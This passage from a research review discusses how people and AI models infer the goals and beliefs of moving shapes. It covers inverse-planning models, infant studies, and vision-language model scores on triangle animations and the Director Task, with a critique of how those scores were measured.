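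SIMPLE classified 91 per cent of these relationships correctly, because two agents who wanted the object in the same place would not have made it jerk back and forth. But it identified only 59 per cent of the goals, while people identified 76 per cent. In one clip, the red agent is taking a blue circle to the yellow landmark when the green agent steals it to take it somewhere else. SIMPLE identified the red agent's goal correctly, but it assigned a high probability to the green agent's goal being to keep the circle away from the yellow landmark. Both goals would make the green agent pull in much the same direction, so the simulated paths fit its motion about equally well.

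How the agents move before they make contact often shows where each was going. SIMPLE adds up errors over the whole clip, so a long struggle can outweigh a few informative seconds at the start. People may give those seconds more weight. However, there were few clips of this kind, and the 95 per cent interval for SIMPLE's score on goals runs from 41 to 77 per cent, so the gap between SIMPLE and people is uncertain.

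SocialGNN's complete failure is also hard to reconcile with its earlier results, which came close to the level of human agreement on clips with new layouts. Ying and colleagues had changed its graph and trained it to do two tasks at once. The same basic network can evidently do well or badly depending on such choices, so its errors here don't show that all pattern-based models would make the same ones.

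### The cost of simulating

SIMPLE requires a lot of computation. With 15 hypotheses over six rounds, it simulates about 90 versions of a single clip. Each version is slow to generate because every agent's planner tracks 50 possible states of the world and tries 1,000 short continuations before choosing an action. Malik and Isik found that SIMPLE used thousands of times as much running time and memory as SocialGNN.

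People usually infer intentions within a few seconds, as Varrier and Finn's viewers did with the coaxing clip. Ying and colleagues accept that SIMPLE probably doesn't describe how people do this so quickly. They suggest that people may run only rough simulations, or use simple rules when these are good enough.

They also propose training a neural network to reproduce SIMPLE's answers directly, an approach called amortised inference. The slow calculation would happen during training, and afterwards the network would estimate the probability of each goal from the movement without running simulations. If the training worked perfectly, these probabilities would match SIMPLE's for every clip.

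### Why the right labels don't reveal the process

SIMPLE's results show that human judgments of these clips are largely what one would expect from someone who infers goals and understands the physics. But predicting people's answers can't settle how they reach them, mainly because they could be recognising patterns learned over years of watching people who have goals, rather than imagining what each agent would do. Someone who has seen hundreds of people struggle over a suitcase can recognise another struggle without simulating it.

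Brain scans might distinguish the two processes when people's answers cannot. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* (Malik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed scans of 25 people watching 50 PHASE clips, each cut to ten seconds. The researchers chose clips on which SocialGNN and SIMPLE gave fairly different results. They expected activity in the superior temporal sulcus to resemble SocialGNN's results and activity in the temporo-parietal junction to resemble SIMPLE's.

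Activity in the right superior temporal sulcus and right temporo-parietal junction resembled both models, SocialGNN and SIMPLE, and each model explained some of the activity that the other did not. In an exploratory analysis of two-second windows, the resemblance to SocialGNN rose and then fell, while the resemblance to SIMPLE grew throughout the clip. This difference in timing was clear in the superior temporal sulcus but only a trend in the temporo-parietal junction. Malik and colleagues suggest that viewers may begin with fast visual processing and then infer goals.

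This account is plausible, but the researchers compared brain activity with SIMPLE's final probabilities for "friendly", "neutral" and "adversarial", not with the steps that led to them. When they used the distances between simulated and observed paths instead, the match was significantly worse. They suspect that these distances represented the model poorly. Still, the scans don't show that the brain simulates paths. The growing resemblance between brain activity and SIMPLE could also mean that viewers became surer of the relationship as the clip went on, however they worked it out.

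Behavioural experiments can be more informative when they test cases where the two accounts make different predictions, as Baker and colleagues did with the gap in the wall. Even these results count only against particular pattern models. The simple rule failed because it used only the dot's latest step. A network trained on many mazes with and without gaps might have learned to lower the probability of B without computing what an agent heading there would have done. The evidence for inverse planning is strongest when people make such judgments in situations unlike any they have met before, but it is hard to be sure that a situation is new to an adult.

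Inverse planning has also succeeded mostly at inferring goals, not beliefs, so far. SIMPLE uses each agent's position and field of view to estimate what it could have seen, because an agent that doesn't know where the ball is will search for it. But it doesn't compare hypotheses about what the agent believes, which Netanyahu and colleagues say would involve too many possibilities. The agents in PHASE also know each other's goals, so neither can mislead the other about what it wants. A model of a deception clip would need hypotheses such as "the large triangle wants the small one to think that the room is empty", with a separate simulation for each thing the small triangle might believe.

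## What AI systems have done on such tasks

Researchers first tested AI systems on goals rather than beliefs, using tests copied from experiments with infants. Babies tend to look longer at events they didn't expect, so an experimenter can show the same event until the baby loses interest, change something, and time how long the baby looks at the new version.

Amanda Woodward used this method in 1998. Infants repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys. The toys then swapped places, and the hand reached either in a new direction for the same toy or in the old direction for the other toy. Infants who had remembered only the movement should have been more surprised by the new direction. Instead, they looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, which suggests that they had seen the earlier reaches as aimed at the toy and not the place. They did not show this pattern when a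 rod replaced the hand.

In Gergely and Csibra's obstacle study, infants looked longer when a shape repeated a detour around a barrier that was no longer there. These infants had to expect the shape to reach its goal efficiently, whereas those in Woodward's study had to work out the hand's goal. Inverse planning assumes both that agents have goals and that they pursue them efficiently.

Infants attribute preferences even to things that look nothing like a person. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) describes an experiment by Luo and Baillargeon in which five-month-olds saw a box start to move across a table by itself. In a version of Woodward's test, the infants then expected the box to keep going to the object it had preferred.

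### Measuring a program's surprise

Researchers can't measure a program's looking time, so they measure how wrong its predictions are. As a film plays, the program keeps predicting what will happen next, and its "surprise" is the distance between the prediction and the event. The program passes if its surprise is greater for the ending that breaks the rule than for the one that follows it. A program that guessed would pass half the time. The two endings must contain similar amounts of movement, since a program that predicts images can make large errors just because a lot is changing on the screen.

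Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues built the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (2021) on this principle. It shows an AI system films of simple shapes, seen from above, moving around a grid, past walls and towards objects. In eight opening films a shape might always go to the same object, and in a ninth it does something expected or unexpected. Gala Stojnić and colleagues compared infants with neural networks in 2023. According to Treger and Ullman, the infants expected a shape to go for an object, whereas the networks often predicted that it would go to a location. The networks had learned where the shape usually went, the kind of regularity that Woodward's infants had ignored.

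AGENT, which Tianmin Shu and colleagues also introduced in 2021, uses three-dimensional animations of self-moving objects. It tests reasoning about preferences and efficient routes, and also whether a system can infer an obstacle hidden from view and predict that an agent will make more effort for something it values more. Adults rated how surprising each film was, and their ratings served as the human standard. Shu and colleagues tested an inverse planner and a neural network that learned to predict paths from examples. The network did worse on kinds of scene that were absent from its training, and the inverse planner came closer to the adults' ratings. SIMPLE and SocialGNN differed in much the same way on the PHASE clips.

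These earlier results came from small networks trained only on animations like those in the tests, whereas a vision-language model has already been trained on a great deal of text and images showing human behaviour.

### What a girl or a ball will do next

Treger and Ullman adapted Woodward's test for eight vision-language models and 200 adults. In 100 films, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog entered from the bottom of the screen and went to one of two objects at the top. The screen turned grey, and the objects reappeared in each other's places. The viewer then saw two pictures, one with the actor at the same object and one with the actor on the same side as before, and chose which was more likely to come next. In another 100 films, a pendulum pushed an inanimate actor, such as a ball, towards one side.

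The researchers counted "same object" as correct for animate actors and "same side" for inanimate ones. Each adult judged one film, with 100 adults per condition, while each model judged all 200 films. The models received up to ten still frames from each film, sampled at two per second.

A model that always chose the same side would score 100 per cent on the balls and 0 per cent on the girls, so neither score means much alone. The table therefore shows how often each viewer chose the same object in each condition. The difference between the two columns measures how much the viewer's choice depended on the kind of actor.

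| Viewer | Same object, animate actor | Same object, inanimate actor | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 |

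With 100 films per condition, a difference of up to about 14 points could easily be due to chance, so the last four models show no sign of distinguishing a girl from a ball in their predictions. The first four clearly do distinguish them, and each is the newer or stronger of the two models from its developer. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not differ significantly from the adults in either condition.

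Treger and Ullman draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They found that the models correctly identified whether an actor was animate 98 per cent of the time on average, but most of them predicted animate behaviour badly. (They write in their discussion that six of the eight models scored between 35 and 53 per cent on the animate films, but their results show five.) Their conclusion is fair for the older models. Claude Opus 4.6 is a less clear case, because it usually predicted that even a girl would return to the same side, but predicted this far more often for a ball.

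The paper also notes that infants of six to nine months reached about 75 per cent in Woodward's animate condition. That figure comes from looking times, not from choosing between two pictures, so it isn't the same measurement. The "correct" answer is also uncertain, since someone who went to the cake the first time may well want the bag the second time, and a quarter of the adults disagreed with that answer.

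The test also differs from a film of triangles because the actors were icons of familiar things. A model could have recognised a dog from its picture and associated dogs with having preferences, without using its movement. The inanimate films also showed a pendulum causing the motion, so a model could have based its answer on the pendulum.

Treger and Ullman also trained smaller networks to see what would make this distinction easier to learn. Each network received a sequence of scenes and predicted whether the actor would go left or right. One version also received an "animate" or "inanimate" label, but was not told what the label meant. With 320 training examples, the labelled version reached 100 per cent accuracy and the unlabelled one about 80 per cent, or 87 per cent with four times as many examples. When a longer version of the task later introduced new actors, the labelled network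 quickly returned to 100 per cent, while the other reached only 65 per cent.

This advantage is unsurprising because the label determines the correct rule. In a fairer experiment, both networks could see two extra scenes that showed whether the actor moved by itself, but only one was first trained to classify actors on that basis. That network then learned the prediction task almost perfectly, while the accuracy of the network trained on everything at once rose from about 60 to 85 per cent as its training set grew. The researchers had still chosen the useful concept for the network, which is often the hard part.

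### Nine models and twelve triangle clips

In August 2026, Kejia Zhang and colleagues published *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, which compares nine vision-language models on the Frith-Happé animations themselves. The test uses four theory-of-mind clips, four goal-directed clips and four random clips, each about twenty seconds long.

The models received each clip as a single picture rather than as video. The picture contained 16 numbered frames from the clip, evenly spaced in time, in four rows of four. The prompt was a question about what happened in the animation and didn't mention minds. Each model generated three descriptions of each clip.

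Three smaller AI models then rated the descriptions, from 0 to 5 for intentionality and from 0 to 3 for appropriateness. Their prompts included the clip's category and script, which human raters also get, but not the name of the model that wrote the description. The table shows the average ratings for the theory-of-mind clips.

| Model | Intentionality (0–5) | Appropriateness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
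| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Average | 2.31 | 0.94 |

A description like "They're dancing together" would get an intentionality score of 2. The average model therefore said the triangles were doing something together on purpose, but seldom that one was trying to affect what the other thought or felt. The models varied a great deal. Grok 4.3 mostly described deliberate movement by one triangle, while the top four models got about as far as saying that one triangle was responding to the other.

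Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with the human averages from Castelli's 2002 study. The non-autistic adults averaged 4.3 for intentionality and 1.7 for appropriateness, and the autistic adults averaged 2.9 and 0.5. Treating each pair of scores as a point on a graph, the distance between the models and each human group is:

- non-autistic adults: √((4.3 − 2.31)² + (1.7 − 0.94)²) = 2.13
- autistic adults: √((2.9 − 2.31)² + (0.5 − 0.94)²) = 0.74 (0.73 from unrounded scores)

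The average model is therefore nearly three times closer to the autistic adults, and each of the nine models is closer to them. The phrase "more than three times closer" in the paper's abstract matches an earlier round of scoring but not these figures.

### Were people and models marked out of the same total?

The distances are meaningful only if people and models were rated on the same scale. Intentionality is scored from 0 to 5 for both. Researchers credit the appropriateness scale to Castelli, but some, including Andersen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, score it up to 3, while others, including Roux and colleagues, score it up to 2.

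Judging by their scores, the adults in the 2002 study seem to have been marked out of 2. The distances Zhang and colleagues report for the other clips imply that the non-autistic adults averaged about 1.7 for appropriateness on goal-directed clips and 1.8 on random ones. A score of 1.8 out of 2 is nearly full marks, as one would expect when the right answer is that two triangles are drifting about. If the maximum had been 3, healthy adults would have lost more than a third of the marks on the easiest clips in the set. The models averaged 2.57 on those clips, which is higher than anyone could score out of 2.

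Multiplying the models' appropriateness scores by two-thirds puts them on a scale of 0 to 2. This correction is crude, because raters may use a three-level scale differently from a four-level one. The table shows how the correction changes the distances.

| Clips | Published: to non-autistic adults | Published: to autistic adults | Rescaled: to non-autistic adults | Rescaled: to autistic adults |
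|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind | 2.13 | 0.73 | 2.26 | 0.60 |
| Goal-directed | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Random | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The main result still holds. All nine models score below the non-autistic adults on theory-of-mind clips, and their scores are closer to those of the autistic adults. The gap between the models and the non-autistic adults is also still much larger on these clips than on the other two kinds.

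Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the models are closer to the autistic adults on theory-of-mind clips but closer to the non-autistic adults on the controls. After rescaling, however, the average model is closer to the autistic adults on all three kinds of clip, so the reported switch between groups may come entirely from the mismatched scales.

Even the remaining result is weaker evidence about autism than it seems. The autistic adults had lower averages on both scales, so nearly any model that scores low will be closer to them, whatever it wrote. A model that produced no relevant description would score 0 on both scales and would also be closer to the autistic adults. Grok 4.3 is closer to them, but at a distance of 1.93 it resembles neither group.

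The human averages are also poor reference points, because they come from only ten people per group and Moessnang and colleagues found no difference in mental-state language between much larger groups. If the two averages were as similar as in that study, the models would be about equally far from both groups. Zhang and colleagues say that the distances are descriptive and not a diagnosis of any model.

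### Numbering, reversing and removing the frames

A model that can't tell the order of the frames will struggle to find a story in them, so Zhang and colleagues compared the numbered grid with an otherwise identical grid without numbers. They checked whether each model, like people, gave theory-of-mind clips the highest intentionality scores, goal-directed clips the next highest and random clips the lowest. Five of the nine models produced this ranking with the numbered grid (GPT-5.5, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Claude Opus 4.7 and both Gemini models), but none did without the numbers.

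Part of the difficulty, then, was following the sequence of pictures. But the average intentionality score for theory-of-mind clips rose only from 2.25 to 2.31. In Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, the expected order appeared because the score for goal-directed clips fell while the score for theory-of-mind clips stayed the same. The numbers helped these two models avoid reading too much into a chase, but did not help them recognise more persuasion.

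The researchers ran two more controls on four of the models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3), with one description per clip instead of three. In one control, they reversed the order of the frames without telling the models. In the other, they showed a single frame from the middle of the clip and said that it came from a short silent animation.

| Version of the theory-of-mind clips | Intentionality | Appropriateness (0–3) |
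|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 2.65 | 1.08 |
| Frames reversed | 2.56 | 1.06 |
| One frame | 1.96 | 0.73 |

Playing a clip backwards should change how a viewer who follows the plot describes it, as it did when Heider and Simmel reversed their film. A coaxing clip in reverse would show a small triangle going back into its enclosure. Someone who described that accurately would score lower on appropriateness, because the judges still compared the description with a script about coaxing the triangle out. The models' appropriateness scores barely fell, most likely because their descriptions depended on where the triangles were and hardly at all on the order of events. However, the scores were already low, so they had little room to fall, and an average over four models could hide changes in individual descriptions.

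When given a single frame, which shows no movement, the models still got about three-quarters of their usual intentionality score. They must have been using details of the picture, such as one triangle being inside a box and the other outside, or the prompt's mention of an animation. On random clips, a single frame raised the intentionality score from 0.98 to 1.48 and cut the appropriateness score by more than half. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing several frames mainly helped these models recognize when a clip had no story.

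Sixteen frames from a twenty-second clip are more than a second apart, so the quick responses that make a clip look like coaxing could fall between them. A person shown the same frames in a grid might also miss the coaxing, but the human averages come from people who watched the films.

Zhang and colleagues checked the 16-frame grid against video, but only on three clips and only with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not one of the nine models. By their measure, ratings of descriptions based on the grid were 86 per cent similar to ratings of descriptions based on video. Sending 64 separate frames raised this to 88 per cent at nearly twelve times the cost, while packing 64 small frames into one grid lowered it to 41 per cent. The 16-frame grid was a sensible choice for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is unknown whether it served the nine models as well.

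### Can AI judges mark the answers?

Human raters scored people's descriptions in the 2002 study, whereas Zhang and colleagues used three models as judges to score the descriptions written by nine other models. They first tested the judges on 14 examples with known scores from Castelli's papers, and all three came within half a point of the expected score every time. This shows that the judges can apply the scale to clear cases, though these published examples may have been in their training data. Nobody compared the judges with human raters on the nine models' descriptions, which may well be longer and more hedged than what a person says after watching a clip.

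An audit also found that the first version of the judges' instructions told them what intentionality score to expect for each clip, based on the human averages, which made the comparison with those averages partly circular. The researchers removed the expected scores and had all the descriptions scored again. The average intentionality score for theory-of-mind clips fell from 2.46 to 2.31, but the closest human group stayed the same for every kind of clip. Excluding ratings in which a judge scored a model from the judge's own developer did not change the medians.

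A model may score low on intentionality even if it can recognize intentions in the animations, and neither check can rule this out. The prompt asked what happened, and a model may answer literally because people usually want a literal description of a picture. One viewer in 1944 also gave a largely literal description. The low appropriateness scores don't rule out this explanation either, since a literal description can lose marks on both scales.

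### Knowing what someone sees

Zhang and colleagues gave the same nine models a second test, the Director Task, which requires them to distinguish their own view from another person's. Three blocks stand on a table, and a partition hides the largest from a "director" on the far side. When the director asks for the largest block to be moved, the right answer is the medium one, because that is the largest one the director can see.

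Over twelve scenes, the models were right 71 per cent of the time when asked which blocks the director could see. They chose the correct block to move only 12 per cent of the time, and chose the hidden block in 78 per cent of cases. Seven of the nine models chose the wrong block in every scene. Seven models also took a control in which nothing was hidden, and each chose correctly in at least 11 of the 12 scenes, so they could find the largest block and follow the instruction.

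The models ranked differently on the two tests, and those that did well on one did not always do well on the other. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered everything in the Director Task correctly but was only third for intentionality on the triangles and tied for sixth on appropriateness. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best on the triangles but always moved the wrong block in the Director Task. With nine models, the correlation between the tests (−0.19) is too uncertain to show whether they are related.

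Gemini 3.5 Flash's failure was also easy to fix. It went from none of the twelve scenes right to all twelve when the question first asked what the director could see and then which block to move. Four of the models improved by at least eight scenes with this change, although GPT-5.4 still got none right. The original question didn't let the models reason in writing before they answered, so it measured what they did without prompting more than what they could work out. People also make this error. In a version of the task by Epley and colleagues, adults reached for the wrong object 24 per cent of the time and young children 52 per cent.

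### Can the models see the movement?

A model that can't perceive how the shapes move will give a poor description of one shape coaxing another, however well it understands persuasion. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested something closer to plain motion perception. They used point-light displays, which show a moving person only as dots at the joints. People readily recognise actions in such displays, and even newborns are sensitive to them.

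One study used 158 displays of one person, made from recordings of actions such as dancing, climbing a ladder and sweeping the floor. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, had to choose the right action from three options. They scored between about 34 and 41 per cent, with GPT-4o highest. Two human viewers were right 93 per cent of the time.

Someone who guessed on 158 displays would usually score between 26 and 41 per cent, so there is little evidence that any of these models recognised the actions. But each model received only eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels, with a window from another part of the recording if its first answer was uninformative. At 30 frames a second, eight frames cover about a quarter of a second, which may not be enough to tell sweeping from mopping or even from dancing. Two people are also a very small comparison group, though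 their lead over the models is too large to be due to chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at choosing from the options but significantly better when the researchers scored its written reasoning for whether it described the right action. This could mean that it identified more actions correctly than its choices showed. The difference could also come from the scoring, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the written reasoning.

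A difficulty with movement would help explain several results from these models, including the insensitivity to reversed frames reported in 2026. It might also have contributed to GPT-4o's repeated use of the same few verbs for the Charade clips, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor match with people on the PHASE clips. In Treger and Ullman's test, where the models could recognise a girl or a ball from a single picture, the best of them did as well as adults. The comparison with the point-light study is only suggestive, because Treger and Ullman's test also asked an easier question and used newer models.

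Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, so the scores don't show the limit of what AI systems can do with moving shapes. Results can change enough from one model to the next to go out of date within months. In the Woodward-style test, only the stronger of each developer's two models was sensitive to the difference between a girl and a ball. On the triangles, GPT-5.5 scored 3.00 for intentionality, compared with 2.17 for GPT-5.4.

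## What a score could show about an artificial agent

Even if a new model describes the Frith-Happé clips as well as the non-autistic adults in Castelli's 2002 study did, there are serious objections to concluding that it can attribute intentions to others. There is one for each of the test's three apparent strengths: the clips contain no faces or dialogue, researchers can compare the model's scores with people's, and the model has to work out what is happening from movement.

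Several other tests for vision-language models show people, including MoMentS, which uses film clips with faces, dialogue and music. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang and colleagues warn that such cues may let a model answer correctly without inferring mental states. The triangle clips lack these cues, but a single still frame contained enough other hints for four models to keep most of their intentionality score.

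An agent's score can be compared with human scores, but the same score may mean different things in a person and a machine. Some intelligence tests include mental arithmetic because people who are good at it tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning. A pocket calculator would get every answer right, but it can't do those other kinds of reasoning. Even if the clips measured theory of mind well in people, which is doubtful, they might measure something else in a model.

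A system could also produce words like "persuade" from the movement without inferring goals or beliefs, because the triangles move differently in each kind of clip. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't fully rule out this shortcut.

### Why a high score may mislead

Researchers have published the scripts of the Frith-Happé clips, the scoring rules and examples of scored answers. A model trained on these papers could recognise the red and blue triangles and repeat what people have written about them, even if it couldn't match each description to its clip. If it described every theory-of-mind clip as coaxing, it would score 5 out of 5 for intentionality each time. It would get full marks for appropriateness on only one clip in four, but that alone would bring its average to 0.75 out of 3, not far below the 0.94 that Zhang and colleagues' nine models averaged. Those models'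 low intentionality scores suggest they weren't doing this, but a later model might.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a related problem, which it calls "training away". If developers keep correcting a model on the test questions it gets wrong, its score rises although its method stays the same. The paper compares this to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table and adds a new entry whenever it fails. New questions help only until the developers train the model on those too, so the paper recommends testing openly available models, which researchers can keep unchanged.

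A model may use mental-state language even for an unfamiliar clip simply because it was trained on human writing. People who write about moving triangles usually describe chases, bullies and lovers, so the model may produce a similar story whatever the clip shows.

Mental-state words can also mislead a model when it reads them. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) followed models through their training. Late in training, the model whose answers were most consistent with mentalizing suddenly got worse on some of the easiest passages, in which a character knows everything the reader knows. The researchers suspect it relied too much on words like "thinks", which writers often use for someone who is mistaken.

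Tests for people have had similar problems. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people look at a room with dots on the walls and a human figure in the middle. They respond faster when the figure can see the same dots as they can, which suggests that they keep track of what the figure sees. But an arrow in place of the figure has the same effect, while a rectangle has none. Perhaps anything that points in a direction, as a triangle does, draws attention that way.

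### Why a low score may mislead

Many video models have trouble following movement far simpler than a chase. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on videos of a single object moving left, right, up or down. Most did little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 53.5 per cent.

A model that answers questions about motion incorrectly may still perceive the motion correctly. In LLaVA-Video-7B, a simple classifier could identify the direction of motion with 99.8 per cent accuracy from the output of the vision component, and with about 95 per cent accuracy from the internal state that produces the answer. Yet the model chose the right answer only 27.6 per cent of the time, so it contained the information but did not connect it to the right words. After training on 100,000 videos of simple moving shapes, it was right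 99.7 per cent of the time on new videos of the same kind.

Models have also had trouble with the order of events. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) found that people could tell whether a video was running forwards or backwards about 80 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of event, but the best model was right only 61 per cent of the time. A model with this difficulty might not be able to tell a triangle leaving an enclosure from one entering it.

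Some newer models clearly do use movement. Hanif, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Don't Glance*, tested eleven open models on computer-generated clips of gears, liquids, hidden objects and chases. When five of the models were given only the last frame of each clip, three scored 14 to 15 points lower, after adjustment for the score a model would get by always giving the same answer.

A system that follows the movement perfectly may still describe it literally, because triangles have no minds. "The small triangle moves out of the rectangle" is true, but would get an intentionality score of 0. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that safety training makes models less willing to attribute minds to animals and machines, without clearly affecting their scores on theory-of-mind tests. A tester could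 ask what most people would say about the clip, but that would partly test what the model has learned about people's descriptions. Asking where a triangle will go next is better, because a model can answer without claiming that triangles have minds.

An agent can fail a harder test for more reasons. In a story that Hu and colleagues discuss, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Some models correctly answered that Sam would expect chocolate, but they gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. They may have ignored what Sam knew, or they may not have connected "transparent" with being able to see inside. People also made more mistakes on changed versions like this one, although the models' scores fell further. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend including control questions for these extra demands, and testing people instead of assuming they would get everything right.

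### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about theory of mind in AI arises because some researchers take it to mean matching human behaviour and others take it to mean matching human computation. A model matches human behaviour if, given an action, it outputs the same mental state that people would infer, and it matches human computation only if it also gets there by the same process. Researchers who say that models have theory of mind have mostly shown that the models' answers match people's. Those who deny it have mostly shown that the answers go wrong when a test is changed slightly, which suggests that the models use a different process.

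In the mirror test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching the dot counts as evidence of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself, or that children pass in the same way.

Hu and colleagues want researchers to test for the computation. They recommend AGENT, the benchmark with three-dimensional animations, partly because it can distinguish a model that has learned a principle from one that has learned only examples. For instance, a model could be trained on scenes in which an agent saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, then tested on a scene in which the shortest route goes through a hole in a barrier.

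However, nobody has established what process people use to interpret moving shapes. The evidence supports both inverse planning and the recognition of visual patterns, so researchers can't yet check whether a model uses the same process as people. A system might also attribute intentions through a different process. It therefore seems more useful to test whether a system's answers change correctly when something relevant changes, such as what a triangle has seen, and stay the same when only the colours change. This test can rule out many shortcuts, although it doesn't reveal the whole process.

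### With and without a question about minds

Gurney and colleagues object that researchers nearly always prompt AI systems to use theory of mind. A question such as "Where will Sally look for her marble?" identifies which character matters and what kind of answer to give. A system could learn to answer such questions yet not consider what people think or want unless asked. Gurney and colleagues call for tests of spontaneous theory of mind as well. A system with this ability might notice that someone is searching for something and offer to help.

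Heider and Simmel asked their first group only to write down what happened in the 1944 film, so they were already testing whether people attribute minds to the shapes without being prompted to. A language model is harder to test this way because it responds only to input, and even "Describe this animation" may suggest a story. A tester can reduce the prompting by giving the model a task that doesn't mention minds, such as predicting where each shape will be in two seconds. The tester then checks whether the predictions take into account what the shapes could have seen.

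A system that doesn't mentalize spontaneously may still be able to. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, solved the Director Task once researchers began by asking it what the director could see. Testers should therefore give the open-ended task first and ask about mental states afterwards, since asking about them earlier would affect the other answers.

### Describing, predicting, revising and acting

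A system may be able to describe an intention without being able to use it. A good test should therefore score four abilities separately.

To test whether a system can describe an intention, researchers show it a new clip of one shape coaxing another and ask what happened. The problems with language affect this test the most, because a model that tends to elaborate may invent a plot, and one that describes the clip literally may leave the plot out.

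A test of predicting the next move could use Treger and Ullman's task with plain shapes in place of pictures. A triangle repeatedly goes to a square instead of a circle, the square and circle swap places, and the system predicts where the triangle will go next.

A language model can identify the mental states of characters in written stories but fail to predict their behaviour. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, identified characters' mental states 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Llama must have been choosing the wrong answer systematically, perhaps because it predicted what a fully informed character would do. When the researchers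 reminded it of the character's mental state, its accuracy rose to 63.2 per cent. The gap isn't universal, however. On a different set of stories, another small model did better at reasoning about how mental states change than at identifying them.

The system must revise its prediction when an obstacle or a belief changes. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes an experiment by Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke that would make a good obstacle task. Infants saw an agent jump over a low wall to reach one target but refuse to jump a medium one. For a second target, it jumped the medium wall but refused a high one. The agent had reached each target once and given up once, so only the height of the walls showed which target it valued more. The infants expected it to choose the second target. A tester could show an AI system the same scenes, then put a high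 wall in front of the second target and a low one in front of the first. The system should predict that the agent will go to the first target, although the agent's preference hasn't changed.

For beliefs, a clip already exists in which the shape's belief and the real situation lead to different predictions. Surian and Geraci (2012), in *Where will the triangle look for it?*, showed infants a red triangle chasing a blue disc. The disc goes through a Y-shaped tunnel and hides in one of two boxes while the triangle watches from the entrance. Later, the disc moves to the other box. In the true-belief version, the triangle sees the move and then briefly leaves the screen. In the false-belief version, it leaves before the move and misses it. In both versions, the triangle then returns, enters the tunnel and stays out of sight for three and a half seconds. An eye tracker recorded which box the infants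 looked at first during that time.

The table shows which box different ways of predicting would lead a viewer to choose.

| Basis for the prediction | True-belief version | False-belief version |
|---|---|---|
| Where the disc is now | second box | second box |
| Where the disc hid first | first box | first box |
| Where the triangle believes the disc is | second box | first box |

Infants about 17 months old looked at the box that matched the triangle's belief in 18 of 24 true-belief trials and 17 of 23 false-belief trials. Of the 23 who looked at a box in both kinds of trial, 11 were right both times and none was wrong both times. If they had been guessing, about six would have been right both times and about six wrong both times. Infants about 11 months old did no better than chance.

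This task meets Quesque and Rossetti's requirement that viewers keep another's mental state distinct from their own, but it doesn't prove that the infants attributed a belief. They could have used the rule that agents look for things where they last saw them. Surian and Geraci reply that infants have passed many different tasks, each of which would need its own rule. The infants may instead have expected an agent that doesn't know where something is to look in the wrong place, which here can only be the first box. A third box would help distinguish ignorance from false belief, because ignorance could lead the triangle to either empty box, while a false belief would lead it to the first one. Gurney and colleagues also note that a well-known earlier study by Onishi and Baillargeon, which measured how long infants looked at a person's search, has not replicated well.

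One test has the system act on what it infers about the triangle. The system controls the disc and tries to make the triangle search the wrong box. The disc has to enter one box while the triangle is watching and move to the other when the triangle isn't. This requires the system to use the triangle's belief about where the disc is, and the result is easy to score.

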